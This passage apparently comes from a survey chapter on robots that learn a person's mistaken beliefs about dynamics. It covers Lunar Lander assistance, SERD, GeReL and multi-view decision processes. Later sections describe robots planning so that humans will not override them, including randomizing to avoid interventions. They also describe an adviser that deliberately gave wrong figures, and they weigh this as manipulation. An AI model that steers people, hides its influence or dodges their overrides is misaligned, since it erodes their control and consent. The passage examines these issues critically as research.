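In a simulation, the experimenter has the advantage of knowing the user's false belief. Reddy and colleagues began with a 7-by-7 grid in which any of the 49 squares could be the target, and collected 1,000 demonstrations for each training task. One simulated user had the four movement keys scrambled in the same way everywhere. For another, the scrambling varied from place to place, so that "left" might take her down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half.

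The learned model predicted both users' expectations better as the number of training tasks grew. The uniform confusion was much easier to learn because that user made the same mistake everywhere in the grid, while the other user's mistakes varied and had to be learned square by square. The action-intent prior improved accuracy for the uniformly confused user and had mixed effects for the other.

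The next simulated user moved a point toward a target using arrow keys. The keys controlled acceleration, but she believed they controlled velocity and that there was no inertia, so the point swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds. The learner correctly inferred this mistaken model from her failed attempts. When the transfer method acted on her inputs, the point tended to move straight to the target.

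Reddy and colleagues also tested whether T_H helps a robot infer rewards. They gave demonstrations from the grid with uniformly scrambled keys to a standard IRL algorithm, maximum causal entropy IRL. When the algorithm assumed that the user knew the real dynamics, it failed to learn her reward function. When it used the T_H learned by inverse soft Q-learning, it inferred accurate rewards, as measured by how much real reward a policy trained on them collected. A third method, which estimated the reward and T_H simultaneously, did better than chance but much worse than learning T_H first. The comparison shows how much the known training tasks contribute, because the simultaneous method had no tasks with known goals.

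All of these simulated users acted nearly optimally under a fixed internal model, as the method assumes. The experiments show that the algorithm can find such a model when one exists, but not whether people have one. Reddy and colleagues addressed that question with human players.

### The Lunar Lander study

Twelve people, nine men and three women with an average age of 24, played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as the training tasks. After 9 to 18 practice episodes, each person played 45 episodes with assistance and 45 without. Some had the assistance first and others second, so that improvement with practice would not favor either condition.

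Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, govern the game's physics. The researchers drew 100 random combinations of these settings and had the learner weight each by how well it described the physics players expected. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings, so they searched over speed alone. The best-fitting internal model ran more slowly than the real game. This fit how people played, since they seemed to underestimate gravity and often hit the ground.

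Assistance raised the success rate and lowered the crash rate by margins that chance could hardly explain. The test statistics were F(1, 11) = 109.58 for successes and F(1, 11) = 126.33 for crashes, both with p < 0.0001. The players also rated each condition from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| "I enjoyed playing the game" | 3.92 | 5.92 |
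| "I didn't crash" | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| "My actions were carried out" | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |

All the differences shown are significant at the 1 percent level except the one for "My actions were carried out". The contrast between the last two rows fits the theory well, because without help people felt that the game responded to their key presses but did not do what they intended.

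It is less clear that the learner had recovered a belief. The assistance cut the lander's average speed by 30 percent, and a slower lander is easier to fly even for someone who understands the physics perfectly. The study compared assistance only with no assistance. A condition in which the game simply ran more slowly, or one in which the assistant used an arbitrary internal model, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

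Slow reactions are another possible explanation. Players made 18 actions per minute without assistance and 84 with it. A player who knows exactly how fast the lander falls but can't move her fingers quickly enough will fire the engine late, and so will a player who believes the game is slower than it is. A learner that attributes every error to mistaken physics can't tell these players apart. Reddy and colleagues raise a related possibility, that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one takes too much mental effort. They don't say how many of the 84 actions came from the player's keys rather than the assistant's substitutions, so the assistant may account for some of the steadier flying.

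The learned model was also much the same for everyone. Reddy and colleagues assisted each new participant using a model trained on the unassisted play of all the earlier ones, then trained a model on that participant's own play and confirmed that it came out the same. A widely shared misconception about gravity would produce this result, but so would a game that is too fast for people to control. Nobody knows the players' true internal models, and the researchers treat the success of the assistance as a reason to trust the one they inferred. A more direct test would ask players to predict where the lander will be after two seconds with its engines off.

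The distinction may not matter for landing safely. If people fly as though the game were slower, an assistant that makes it behave that way will help them. It would matter if a robot tried to explain the physics to a player who already understood it. The internal models were also very small, with only a handful of parameters in the continuous tasks. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that larger models would need better ways of ruling out false explanations.

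Their assumption of a fixed T_H may also fail outside a short experiment. In the Minecraft study, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a model that used the player's earlier moves predicted her next move better than one that used only the current state. One of several possible explanations is that people's ideas about a game change as they play it.

### Estimating the goal and the belief together

Outside an experiment, a robot seldom gets to watch people perform tasks whose rewards it already knows. The method that Reddy and colleagues adapted for their comparison tries to do without such tasks. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, defined a problem with three unknowns: the person's reward function R, her internal dynamics T_H and the real dynamics T. Their method, SERD, looks for the combination that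 makes the recorded behavior most likely. Leaving out the starting state, the quantity to maximize is

Σ [ log π(a | s; R, T_H) + log T(s′ | s, a) ]

The left-hand term measures how well the goal and the belief explain her choices, and the right-hand term measures how well the real dynamics explain what followed. If T_H and T are separate, the outcomes provide no evidence about her beliefs, so the robot must infer both R and T_H from her choices alone. The problem is much easier if they are the same, because the outcomes then help determine T_H.

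In their experiments, Herman and colleagues assumed that the expert's beliefs about the dynamics were correct. The simulated expert crossed a satellite map knowing that a move succeeded 80 percent of the time on open ground and 30 percent in forest. SERD needed fewer demonstrations than two other IRL methods to predict the expert's behavior, and its estimates transferred better to a second map. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics from noisy expert demonstrations*, also estimated how randomly the expert acts, but again assumed the expert's beliefs were correct and left false beliefs to future work.

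SERD as tested therefore helps a robot that knows less about the world than the person it watches. Herman (2020), in *Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Problems*, describes a household robot that has to carry things to a couch. Its owner shows it a route around the carpet because she knows the carpet slows it down. A robot that assumes the floor is the same everywhere will conclude that she likes it to travel close to the walls or windows. SERD can infer from the detour that the carpet is slow, even though the robot has never seen anyone cross it.

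The more recent *RENEW* (2026) also relies on people's knowledge of the world. It trains a robot's model of the dynamics on human preferences between recorded sequences of behavior. In one example, a maze-solving agent has a faulty model that lets it pass through walls. Someone who judges the sequences by how good they are may prefer the one that goes through the wall, because it reaches the goal faster, but someone who judges them by whether they could happen will reject it, and the robot can use that preference to correct its model.

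Another possible explanation for the detour around the carpet is that the owner wrongly thinks the carpet is slow to cross. Reddy and colleagues' method would lead to this explanation, because it assumes the robot's model is correct and attributes every disagreement to the person's error. If the robot's model is wrong, the method will replace a sensible instruction with a bad one. Herman and colleagues noted that comparing the expert's beliefs with the real dynamics might yield policies that outperform the expert, but their experiments did not test this.

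Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, tried to infer a human's reward and false belief together. In their setup, the human rates the robot's behavior rather than operating it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might stay out of the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for leaving the room dirty. A robot that assumes she understands its abilities will misread the rating.

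Gong and Zhang assume that the rater uses her reward function and her beliefs to form an idea of what the robot ought to do, and then rates its behavior by how well it matches that idea. The expected rating is the highest possible rating times the geometric mean of the probabilities that she would assign to the robot's actions. If the top rating is 5 and the robot takes three actions to which she gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the expected rating is about 2.2. Their method, GeReL, starts with prior probabilities for the reward weights and for each transition, and updates both using the ratings. An exact calculation would be intractable, so GeReL uses variational inference, which searches a family of simpler distributions for a close match to the exact one.

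In a simulated 7-by-7 grid with one good corner and one bad one, the rater had one of two false beliefs. She had either swapped up and down or mixed up all four directions. The table shows how far each method's estimates were from the truth, so smaller numbers are better.

| Method | Reward error, up and down swapped | Belief error, up and down swapped | Reward error, all four mixed up | Belief error, all four mixed up |
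|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| Variant of SERD for ratings | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| GeReL with the real dynamics assumed | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |

The two methods that assumed the rater's beliefs were correct converged on roughly the opposite of her preferences when up and down were swapped. The simulation somewhat favors GeReL because the simulated rater judged behavior by her reward and her belief, as GeReL assumes.

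Gong and Zhang's study with people is closer to the real problem. Participants rated a robot that fetches coffee and can hold an umbrella when it rains, at the risk of spilling the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one, with 12 usable responses in each group. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill, but participants expected the reverse before they saw the robot at work. The humanoid group rated the risk of a spill at 3.58 out of 5, and the wheeled group rated it at 2.92 (p = 0.047). The humanoid group also cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83, p = 0.027). From participants' later ratings, GeReL inferred the direction of both differences correctly. The version that assumed participants' beliefs were correct got the difference in preferences backward.

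This is encouraging, but the groups were small, and the study checks only which group scored higher, so it doesn't show whether the method got any one person's beliefs right. The deeper difficulty, which Gong and Zhang acknowledge, is that more explanations fit the same feedback when beliefs can vary as well as rewards. They address this by assuming a particular form for the probabilities of the reward weights, so some of what GeReL finds depends on that choice. A separate literature studies how far such assumptions can be avoided.

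### Evidence that feedback reflects beliefs

All these methods assume that people's beliefs about dynamics affect the feedback they give. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomized trial with 211 people, mostly university students. Participants helped plan routes for Elfie, a cartoon elf who wants a cookie on the far side of a field of holes. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw Elfie carry out a plan, so experience could not change what they had learned from the instructions.

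Participants then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a better shape, and placing obstacles to make Elfie replan. In all three kinds of feedback, those who thought the edges were more dangerous favored routes farther from them, so a designer can't avoid the problem by asking for preferences instead of corrections.

The researchers also estimated how much of the instructions' effect passed through perceived risk, which they measured by asking how likely Elfie was to slip on a route near the edge. When the pictures showed grass, the instructions shifted feedback by 0.59 standard deviations through perceived risk and by another 0.48 directly. When the pictures showed ice, the figures were 0.33 and 0.66. Measured belief accounted for a little over half of the total effect on grass and about a third on ice. The rest may reflect beliefs that the single question did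 not capture, or a tendency to do what the instructions seemed to recommend, although the researchers worded them as descriptions to make this less likely. The trial supports the premise that false beliefs affect feedback, but it does not show that an algorithm can remove their influence.

People can also be wrong about the situation they are in. Reddy's thesis, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2022), describes a drone operator who may misjudge where the drone is by misreading the camera image, or may know where it is but mispredict what the joystick will do. It treats both errors as rational behavior under false beliefs, with a separate method for each. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the approach to people who evaluate an AI system after seeing only part of what it did. It represents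 the evaluator's belief as a function that assigns, for each observation, probabilities to the full sequences of events that could have produced it, and uses these to calculate how often she thinks each transition occurred. A learner with a good model of that function can interpret her evaluation as a judgment of what she thought had happened.

### What counts as help

Reddy and colleagues use T_H in two ways that imply different ideas of help. In the transfer method, the robot brings about the next state that the person expected from her action. In their reward-learning experiment, the robot uses T_H to infer what she wants and can then plan for it with the real dynamics.

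If the robot can produce the next state the person expects at every step, doing so is enough. She is in effect operating the machine she believes in, so any plan that is good for that machine will work. This is why the approach works well in the lander and drinks examples, where her errors are about the controls.

This approach fails when a person's errors concern parts of the world that the robot cannot change. Suppose a woman is steering a delivery cart by remote control to a house across a river. She has the left and right keys confused, and she also thinks the bridge is open when it is closed. The bridge is two minutes away, and the other route, through a tunnel, takes six. The robot corrects her steering, so the cart goes to the bridge as she intended, but the robot cannot get it across. The cart has to go back and take the tunnel, and it arrives after ten minutes instead of six. The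 robot brought about every intermediate state she wanted, but she wanted them only because she thought the bridge was open.

The matching rule can also reproduce a person's low expectations. Suppose she thinks that a button gives coffee eight times in ten, and the robot can choose between a button that does so and one that gives coffee nine times in ten. The formula selects the less reliable button because it matches her forecast exactly. She would presumably prefer the other, but the formula doesn't account for this preference because it contains no reward function.

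A robot that had inferred her goal would choose the better button and send the cart through the tunnel from the start. To do this, it needs to know her reward function as well as her beliefs, and a mistake about the reward could take the cart somewhere she never wanted it to go. It would also have to allow for her reaction, because she still thinks the bridge is open. A turn toward the tunnel will look to her like a steering fault, and she may well turn the cart back.

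## The view that the robot should plan around the human's mistaken responses

Sending the delivery cart toward the tunnel is the better plan, but it achieves little if the woman at the controls keeps turning the cart back toward the bridge. The robot could instead predict how she will respond to each action it might take, given her mistaken beliefs, and choose the plan that turns out best once she has responded.

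*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this idea. Its motivating example is a self-driving car whose driver can take the wheel at any time. People tend to give rare events too much weight, so the driver may take over to avoid a very unlikely danger and end up with a worse trip.

### The game and the value of a commitment

A multi-view decision process has two players, a set of states, actions for each player, a discount factor and a single reward function. Both players know the reward function, so the robot doesn't have to infer it, unlike in an assistance game. The players disagree only about the dynamics. The robot plans with T_R, which is correct by assumption, and the human plans with T_H. Any pair of policies therefore has two expected values, u_R under T_R and u_H under T_H.

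The robot goes first by committing to a policy for the whole game. The human observes this policy and chooses the response that is best according to her own model. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. The value of a robot policy is

value(π_R) = u_R(π_R, B(π_R)), where B(π_R) = argmax over π_H of u_H(π_R, π_H)

The human's response B depends on T_H, but u_R measures the result using T_R. If several responses look equally good to her, the definition uses the one that is worst in reality. Dimitrakakis and colleagues see the best response as what a person settles into after getting used to how the robot behaves, rather than as a reply that drivers calculate by studying a policy.

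It may seem odd that commitment should matter between players who want the same thing. In a standard example from Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, it matters because the players' payoffs differ. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

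If both players choose at once, the row player picks Up, which gives a higher payoff whatever the column player does. The column player answers with Left, and the row player gets 1. If the row player can commit to Down beforehand, the column player prefers Right and the row player gets 2. If the row player instead commits to tossing a coin between Up and Down, the column player is still willing to choose Right, and the row player averages 2.5.

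False beliefs can produce the same structure. Suppose each pair of actions leads to either a good state or a bad one, and the players disagree about the odds. Each pair of actions then has one expected payoff under T_R and another under T_H, much as if the players had different interests. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that any two-player stochastic game, even one between opponents, has an equivalent multi-view decision process, so a disagreement about facts can be as hard to manage as a conflict of interest.

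### How much the robot gains by knowing the human's model

Dimitrakakis and colleagues compare three robot policies. The jointly optimal policy is the robot's half of the best pair of policies under T_R, and its value assumes that the human plays the other half. The best achievable policy has the highest value once she responds according to T_H. A naive robot plays its half of the jointly optimal pair because it wrongly expects her to share its model. The values satisfy

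jointly optimal ≥ best achievable ≥ naive

No pair of policies can beat the jointly optimal one. The best achievable policy is at least as good as the naive policy, because the naive policy is one of the robot's options. Knowing T_H therefore never hurts the robot.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the naive robot's loss relative to the joint optimum is at most 2Δ/(1 − γ)², where Δ is again the largest L1 distance between the two models. Like Viano and colleagues' similar bound, this one is uninformative unless the two models are very close. With a discount factor of 0.95, it exceeds the largest possible loss once the human misplaces a little over one percentage point of probability.

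Dimitrakakis and colleagues give a second bound, which ignores errors that don't affect what the human does. It depends on how far her actual response is from the one the robot wanted. They weight this difference by influence, which is the most a player can change the probabilities of the next state by switching actions. The robot's real influence is calculated with T_R, and its perceived influence with T_H.

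Suppose a car's software can turn on a stability system that halves the risk of a skid, but the driver thinks the system does nothing. The software's real influence is substantial and its perceived influence is zero, so the software can turn the system on without changing how she drives. If she thought the system caused skids, the software's perceived influence would be large, and she might respond by taking over. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove a lower bound on what a robot gains by planning around the human instead of acting naively. For a given real effect, the bound is higher when the human perceives less of that effect.

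These results show which factors matter more clearly than they show how much each one matters. Two of the three peer reviewers found the bounds hard to interpret, according to the reviews published by NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper.

### Why planning is hard

Finding the best commitment is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Letchford and colleagues proved this for stochastic games, and the result also holds for multi-view decision processes because the two are equivalent. One of their proofs uses the knapsack problem, in which the task is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. In a car, the items could be maneuvers. Each has a real benefit but also what the driver sees as drawbacks, and she will refuse to let the car drive if these add up to too much. The car must find the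 most valuable set of maneuvers that she will tolerate.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, a planner needs to know only the current state. Here it also needs to know what the robot has committed to do later, because the human's current choice depends on that commitment. For example, she might let the car join a toll road only because it has committed to leaving at the first exit. Once they reach the exit, staying on would be faster, and she may no longer find it worthwhile to override the car if it does. But she would have kept the car off the toll road if it had planned to stay on. Dimitrakakis and colleagues show that the best policy can even depend on which states the players have already visited.

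Their algorithm finds an approximate solution by working backward from the last step. At each state it calculates the value of every pair of actions to each player:

Q_i(s, a_R, a_H) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_s′ T_i(s′ | s, a_R, a_H) V_i(s′), for i = R and i = H

Here ρ is the shared reward and V_i is the value that player i expects from the next state onward. For each action the human might take, the algorithm solves a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve quickly. This finds the mixture of robot actions with the highest Q_R that makes that human action her best choice according to Q_H. The algorithm keeps the best of these mixtures, records its value to each player and moves back a step.

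The algorithm works out the later steps first, so it can't find plans that depend on the robot keeping a promise it would later prefer to break. It would therefore miss the deal over the toll road. One NIPS reviewer objected that the algorithm isn't guaranteed to come close to the best policy. Another doubted that working backward was valid at all, since these games can have several equilibria with different values.

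### The highway and the food-and-shelter simulations

Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested the algorithm in what they call intervention games. The human can override any of the robot's actions, but doing so carries a penalty that represents her effort. They ran two simulations, each lasting 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.95.

| | Highway | Food and shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a destination using lanes that differ in speed and risk | Find food on a 5-by-5 grid and keep a shelter standing |
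| Human's error | Overestimates the chance of an accident | Overestimates the chance that a move goes wrong, especially a diagonal one |
| Range of errors tested | Up to a factor of 50 | Skew of 0 to 0.5 toward pure chance |
| Error while the cost varied | A factor of 25 | 0.25 |
| Range of costs tested | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Cost while the error varied | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Range of rewards | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 |

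The researchers tried three versions of the planning robot. One used only deterministic policies, another could randomize, and the third took a single rule from the deterministic plan and followed it throughout. They compared these with a naive robot and with a robot that adopted the human's false model.

All three planning robots did considerably better than both alternatives, and the one that could randomize did slightly better than the other two. Their results came close to the joint optimum when the human's error was small. They also improved as overriding became more expensive, because she then did it less. (In the highway simulation the same setting also determined the cost of driving slowly, so the two effects are hard to separate.)

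When the penalty for overriding was small, the naive robot did worse than the robot that acted on the human's false beliefs. *Research Spotlight*, an undated Saarland Informatics Campus summary of work by Radanovic's research group, concludes more generally that making one player's model more accurate can make the joint result worse if that player ignores the other player's errors.

### A two-lane example

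Suppose a trip consists of many equal stretches of road. The slow lane has no risk of an accident and is worth 1 per stretch. The fast lane is worth 3 per stretch, but an accident there subtracts 100. The real chance of an accident is 0.5 percent per stretch, so the fast lane is worth 2.5 on average. The human thinks the chance is 3 percent, so she values the fast lane at 0. Overriding the car subtracts 0.2 from her payoff.

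A naive robot chooses the fast lane. The human expects 0 if she leaves it alone and 0.8 if she overrides, so she overrides on every stretch and they earn 0.8. A robot that shared her false belief would choose the slow lane and earn 1. The car ends up in the slow lane either way, but overriding the naive robot lowers the reward by 0.2.

A planning robot can do better than both by choosing its lane at random. In the formal game both players act at the same time, so the human knows the odds but not which lane the robot will pick. If the robot picks the fast lane with probability p, leaving it alone is worth 1 − p to her and overriding is worth 0.8, so she leaves it alone as long as p is below 0.2. When p is just under 0.2, the true value of the trip is about 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.3 per stretch.

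| Cost of an override | Naive robot | Robot that shares her belief | Planning robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

If the cost of overriding is 0.6, overriding is worth only 0.4 to her, so she leaves the planning robot alone as long as p is below 0.6. When p is just under 0.6, the trip is worth about 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.9 per stretch. She still overrides the naive robot, so the higher cost only makes its result worse. Once the cost is above 1, she stops overriding, and the naive robot reaches the joint optimum without planning.

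### If the human sees only the next move

The lottery works only because the human can't see the result before she decides. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, argue that a real person can usually see what the machine is about to do but doesn't know its whole policy. In their game, the machine proposes an action and the human allows or overrides it. They assume she expects the machine to agree with her from the next step onward. She therefore overrides exactly when, according to her own model, her preferred action is better than the proposed one by more than the penalty for overriding.

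Under this rule she would override the car whenever the lottery picked the fast lane. The car needs a compromise that she will accept when she sees it. Suppose there is also a middle lane, worth 2.1 per stretch before accounting for accidents. Its real accident risk is 0.2 percent, which makes it worth 1.9. She thinks the risk is 1.2 percent, which makes it worth 0.9 to her. That is only 0.1 less than the slow lane, and she loses 0.2 by overriding, so she lets the car use the middle lane.

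Sometimes there is no acceptable compromise. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that collects good rocks and avoids bad ones. The machine knows that the rover's sensor works well from a distance, but the human thinks it is unreliable, so she wants to drive to every rock and measure it up close. If the machine measures a rock from halfway, she still won't trust the reading and may not let the rover pick the rock up. The machine could repeat the measurement until she is convinced, but that might take longer than visiting every rock.

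A robot may be able to commit to a policy without asking the human to study it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a robot that labels several buttons with different policies and then follows whichever one the human selects. The paper proves that a robot trying to help people reach their goals never does worse by committing to its best policy in a way they can know. That argument concerns a human who is unsure what the robot will do, but a driver who is wrong about the road could use knowledge of the robot's policy to block a good plan.

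### How well the robot must know the human

Dimitrakakis and colleagues give the robot the human's exact model, which no real robot would have. *Multi-view Sequential Games*, a related preprint (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), tests helpers with different amounts of knowledge. In the experiments, a helper could be useful even when its beliefs about the human's model were inaccurate.

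On the three-lane road, for example, a human who exaggerates the accident risk by any factor from about 3.7 to 6.5 will override the fast lane and accept the middle one, so the robot's best plan is the same across that range. A robot that estimates the factor at 4 when it is really 6 loses nothing. If the real factor is 8, though, she will override the middle lane too, and they will earn 0.8. The robot needs to know which lanes she will accept, but it doesn't need to know exactly how much she exaggerates the risk.

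Overrides are evidence of what the human will tolerate. In the food-and-shelter world, Çelikok and colleagues' machine started without knowing the size of the simulated human's error or the penalty she incurred for overriding. It inferred both within about the first 10 of 100 steps, and then did consistently better than either a naive machine or the human alone.

A robot can also predict responses without representing beliefs at all. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, describes a version of the assistance game in which the robot has only a probability distribution over the human's responses to each of its possible policies. The difficulty is getting that distribution right. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, use a much simpler model of a person who takes advice:

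actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

Here θ is the adherence level, the share of the time she follows the advice. Since θ stays the same whatever the system recommends, planning reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process that can be solved efficiently. The best recommendation stays the same over whole intervals of θ, so a small error in estimating θ often does no harm. But Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if the system ignores θ, even rare departures from its advice can make the result arbitrarily worse than both following the advice exactly and keeping to her usual practice. For example, the best route for someone who follows directions exactly might run along a cliff, which would be terrible for someone who occasionally turns left out of habit.

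The basic version can't represent a driver who always accepts a recommendation to take the middle lane but never one to take the fast lane. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend it to adherence levels that vary with the state or the action.

### Evidence from people

Both of Dimitrakakis and colleagues' 2017 simulations also used simulated humans. The best evidence that planning around real people's responses can help comes from research on advice. For *When Suboptimal Rules* (2015), Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues recruited 300 people to play one of two games with the best possible advice, with deliberately worse but more intuitive advice, or with no advice.

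In one game, the player bids for a company whose value to its seller is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The company is worth x times as much to the player, and the seller accepts any bid above its value to the seller. If the seller accepts a bid of b, that value averages b/2, so the player's average profit is b(x − 2)/2. She should therefore bid 0 when x is below 2 and 100 when it is above 2. Only 3 percent of bids made without advice were optimal. The intuitive adviser moved its recommendation toward what people would find reasonable. For example, when x was 1.6, it recommended a bid of about 11 instead of 0.

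With the best advice, 35 percent of bids were within 10 of the optimum when x was below 2, and almost 43 percent when x was above 2. With the intuitive advice, the figures were 40 and 64 percent. When x was 1 or 3, the two advisers recommended the same bid, but people followed the intuitive adviser more often, perhaps because its earlier advice had led them to trust it. Levy and Sarne (2016), in *Intelligent Advice Provisioning for Repeated Interaction*, later designed advisers for people who play many times. In tests with hundreds of participants, these raised either profits or satisfaction and at least matched the intuitive adviser on the other measure.

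Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also cite field studies. In one, merchants at an auto-parts retailer overrode a data-driven tool 71 percent of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8 percent. In another, at warehouses run by Alibaba, a Chinese retail company, researchers changed the recommended box size for orders where workers were likely to reject the original size. Rejections fell by 19.3 percent and packing time by 4.5 percent.

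### A human who learns

In a multi-view decision process, the human adapts to the robot's policy but never learns about the world. A real driver might notice that the fast lane is safer than she thought, because over 1,000 stretches in that lane she would expect 30 accidents and see about 5. If the car stays in the slow lane to avoid conflict with her, she never gets this evidence, so planning around her false belief can help preserve it.

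*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) models a human who can learn. The robot knows the payoffs of a repeated game, while the human starts with possibly wrong beliefs about them and may discover the real ones during play. When many rounds remain, the robot can benefit from accepting a poor result now to show the human a better option. A human who learns is also harder to predict. *Research Spotlight* describes later work by Radanovic's group in which the robot adapts to a partner whose behavior changes over time. Their method has a performance guarantee if the changes are gradual, but achieving the same guarantee for abrupt changes would require solving a computationally intractable problem.

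### When steering is manipulation

A robot that plans this way chooses its actions partly for their effect on what the human will do, which looks a lot like manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that systems designed to account for people's strategic responses may end up manipulating them. In a related method, an AI makes some actions harder for a person or changes how much effect her actions seem to have. *Research Spotlight* calls this a form of "adversarial attack" on her.

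*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) considers whether a system has an incentive to influence someone, whether it intends to, and how unaware the person is of how it does so. The planning robot has the incentive, because its reward depends on the human's response. It also has intent in the relevant sense, because it calculates that response when comparing plans. But it doesn't have to hide anything. The driver can see that the car is in the middle lane, and she would still have no reason to take over if it told her that it chose this lane because she would override the fast one.

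The robot could still benefit from secrecy, since the guaranteed gain from planning is larger when the human perceives less of the robot's influence. In Elmalech and colleagues' other game, the intuitive adviser went as far as giving a deliberately wrong figure to participants who were estimating the chance that two students in a class share a birthday. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) classes deliberately causing false beliefs as deception, a special case of harmful manipulation. Yet these participants ended up closer to the truth than those who heard the correct figure, because many of the latter didn't believe it.

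The usual defense of steering is that it serves the person's own goal. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) acknowledges that a broad definition of manipulation also covers influence that needn't harm anyone, such as pictures of the dangers of smoking. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many ethicists consider manipulation harmful in itself because manipulated people don't control their own behavior. A good outcome is therefore not enough to justify it to them.

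Consent seems to matter more. Çelikok and colleagues imagine someone who asks a self-driving car to help her eat healthily. The car takes a slightly longer route to a vegan restaurant so that she won't pass a doughnut shop and give in to temptation. Unlike the driver who never asked the car to manage her fear of the fast lane, this person asked for the kind of help she gets. She can also still override the car, so it is hard to see what is wrong with the detour.

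The defense also depends on the robot being right about the world, and people sometimes override a machine because they have information it lacks. Alibaba's workers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than the algorithm recommended, because it didn't account for some items being foldable. When Çelikok and colleagues gave the correct model to the human and the wrong one to the machine, the machine learned from her overrides to perform about as well as she did. This safeguard works only if the penalty for overriding is low enough that people still do it. In the two-lane example, raising that penalty from 0.2 to 1.2 increases the naive robot's result from 0.8 to 2.5 per stretch if the robot is right about the accidents, but reduces it from 0.8 to 0 if the human is right.

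## The view that the robot should meet the human's expectations, not maximize a learned reward

The car that plans around its driver's false beliefs still tries to maximize her reward function, and so does a robot that first works out what she wrongly believes. Sreedharan and Mechergui (2024), in *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch*, argue that a robot should instead try to bring about the outcomes a person had in mind when she wrote the reward function. On their account, she picks the numbers by imagining how the robot will respond to them. If she imagines the robot's world wrongly, her numbers suit the world she imagined instead of the real one. She still wants the same outcomes, so the robot should treat the numbers as evidence of what those outcomes are.

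Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction in a thought experiment in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Alice thinks of a task for Bob, a learning agent, and then needs a signal that will get him to do it. Abel and colleagues suggest treating reward as that signal rather than as the task itself.

### From expectations to rewards

Sreedharan and Mechergui describe expectations using occupancy frequency. This is the share of its time that a robot following a given policy spends in a state, with later steps counting for less:

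x(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(the robot is in s at step t)

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot spends its first step at its dock, its second in the hallway and all later steps in the kitchen. The frequencies are then 0.1 for the dock, 0.09 for the hallway and 0.81 for the kitchen.

If rewards depend only on states, the value of a policy is proportional to Σ x(s) r(s), where x(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s. A reward function therefore weights the time spent in each state, whereas an expectation constrains it. An expectation consists of a set of states, a relation such as = or >, and a number from 0 to 1. "Stay out of the nursery" becomes x(nursery) = 0, and "get to the kitchen" becomes x(kitchen) > 0. A person's expectation set contains all of her conditions. Sreedharan and Mechergui don't assume that people think in these numbers,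 only that conditions of this form can represent what they have in mind.

A reward function is human-sufficient if, in the human's own model, every policy she thinks the robot might choose in response would meet all her expectations. A human-sufficient reward function is misspecified if at least one of its optimal policies in the robot's world breaks an expectation. A policy is expectation-aligned if it meets all her expectations in the robot's world. The robot's job is to find such a policy or recognize that none exists.

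### The state she thinks impossible

These definitions give a simple account of unwanted side effects. Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup from the far side of a dining table. Its owner gives it 10 points for the cup and takes off 1 point for each step. She doesn't want it on the table, but she believes it can't climb, so she doesn't think to penalize it for that. In her model, the best the robot can do is go around the table in five steps, for a score of 5, and her reward function is human-sufficient.

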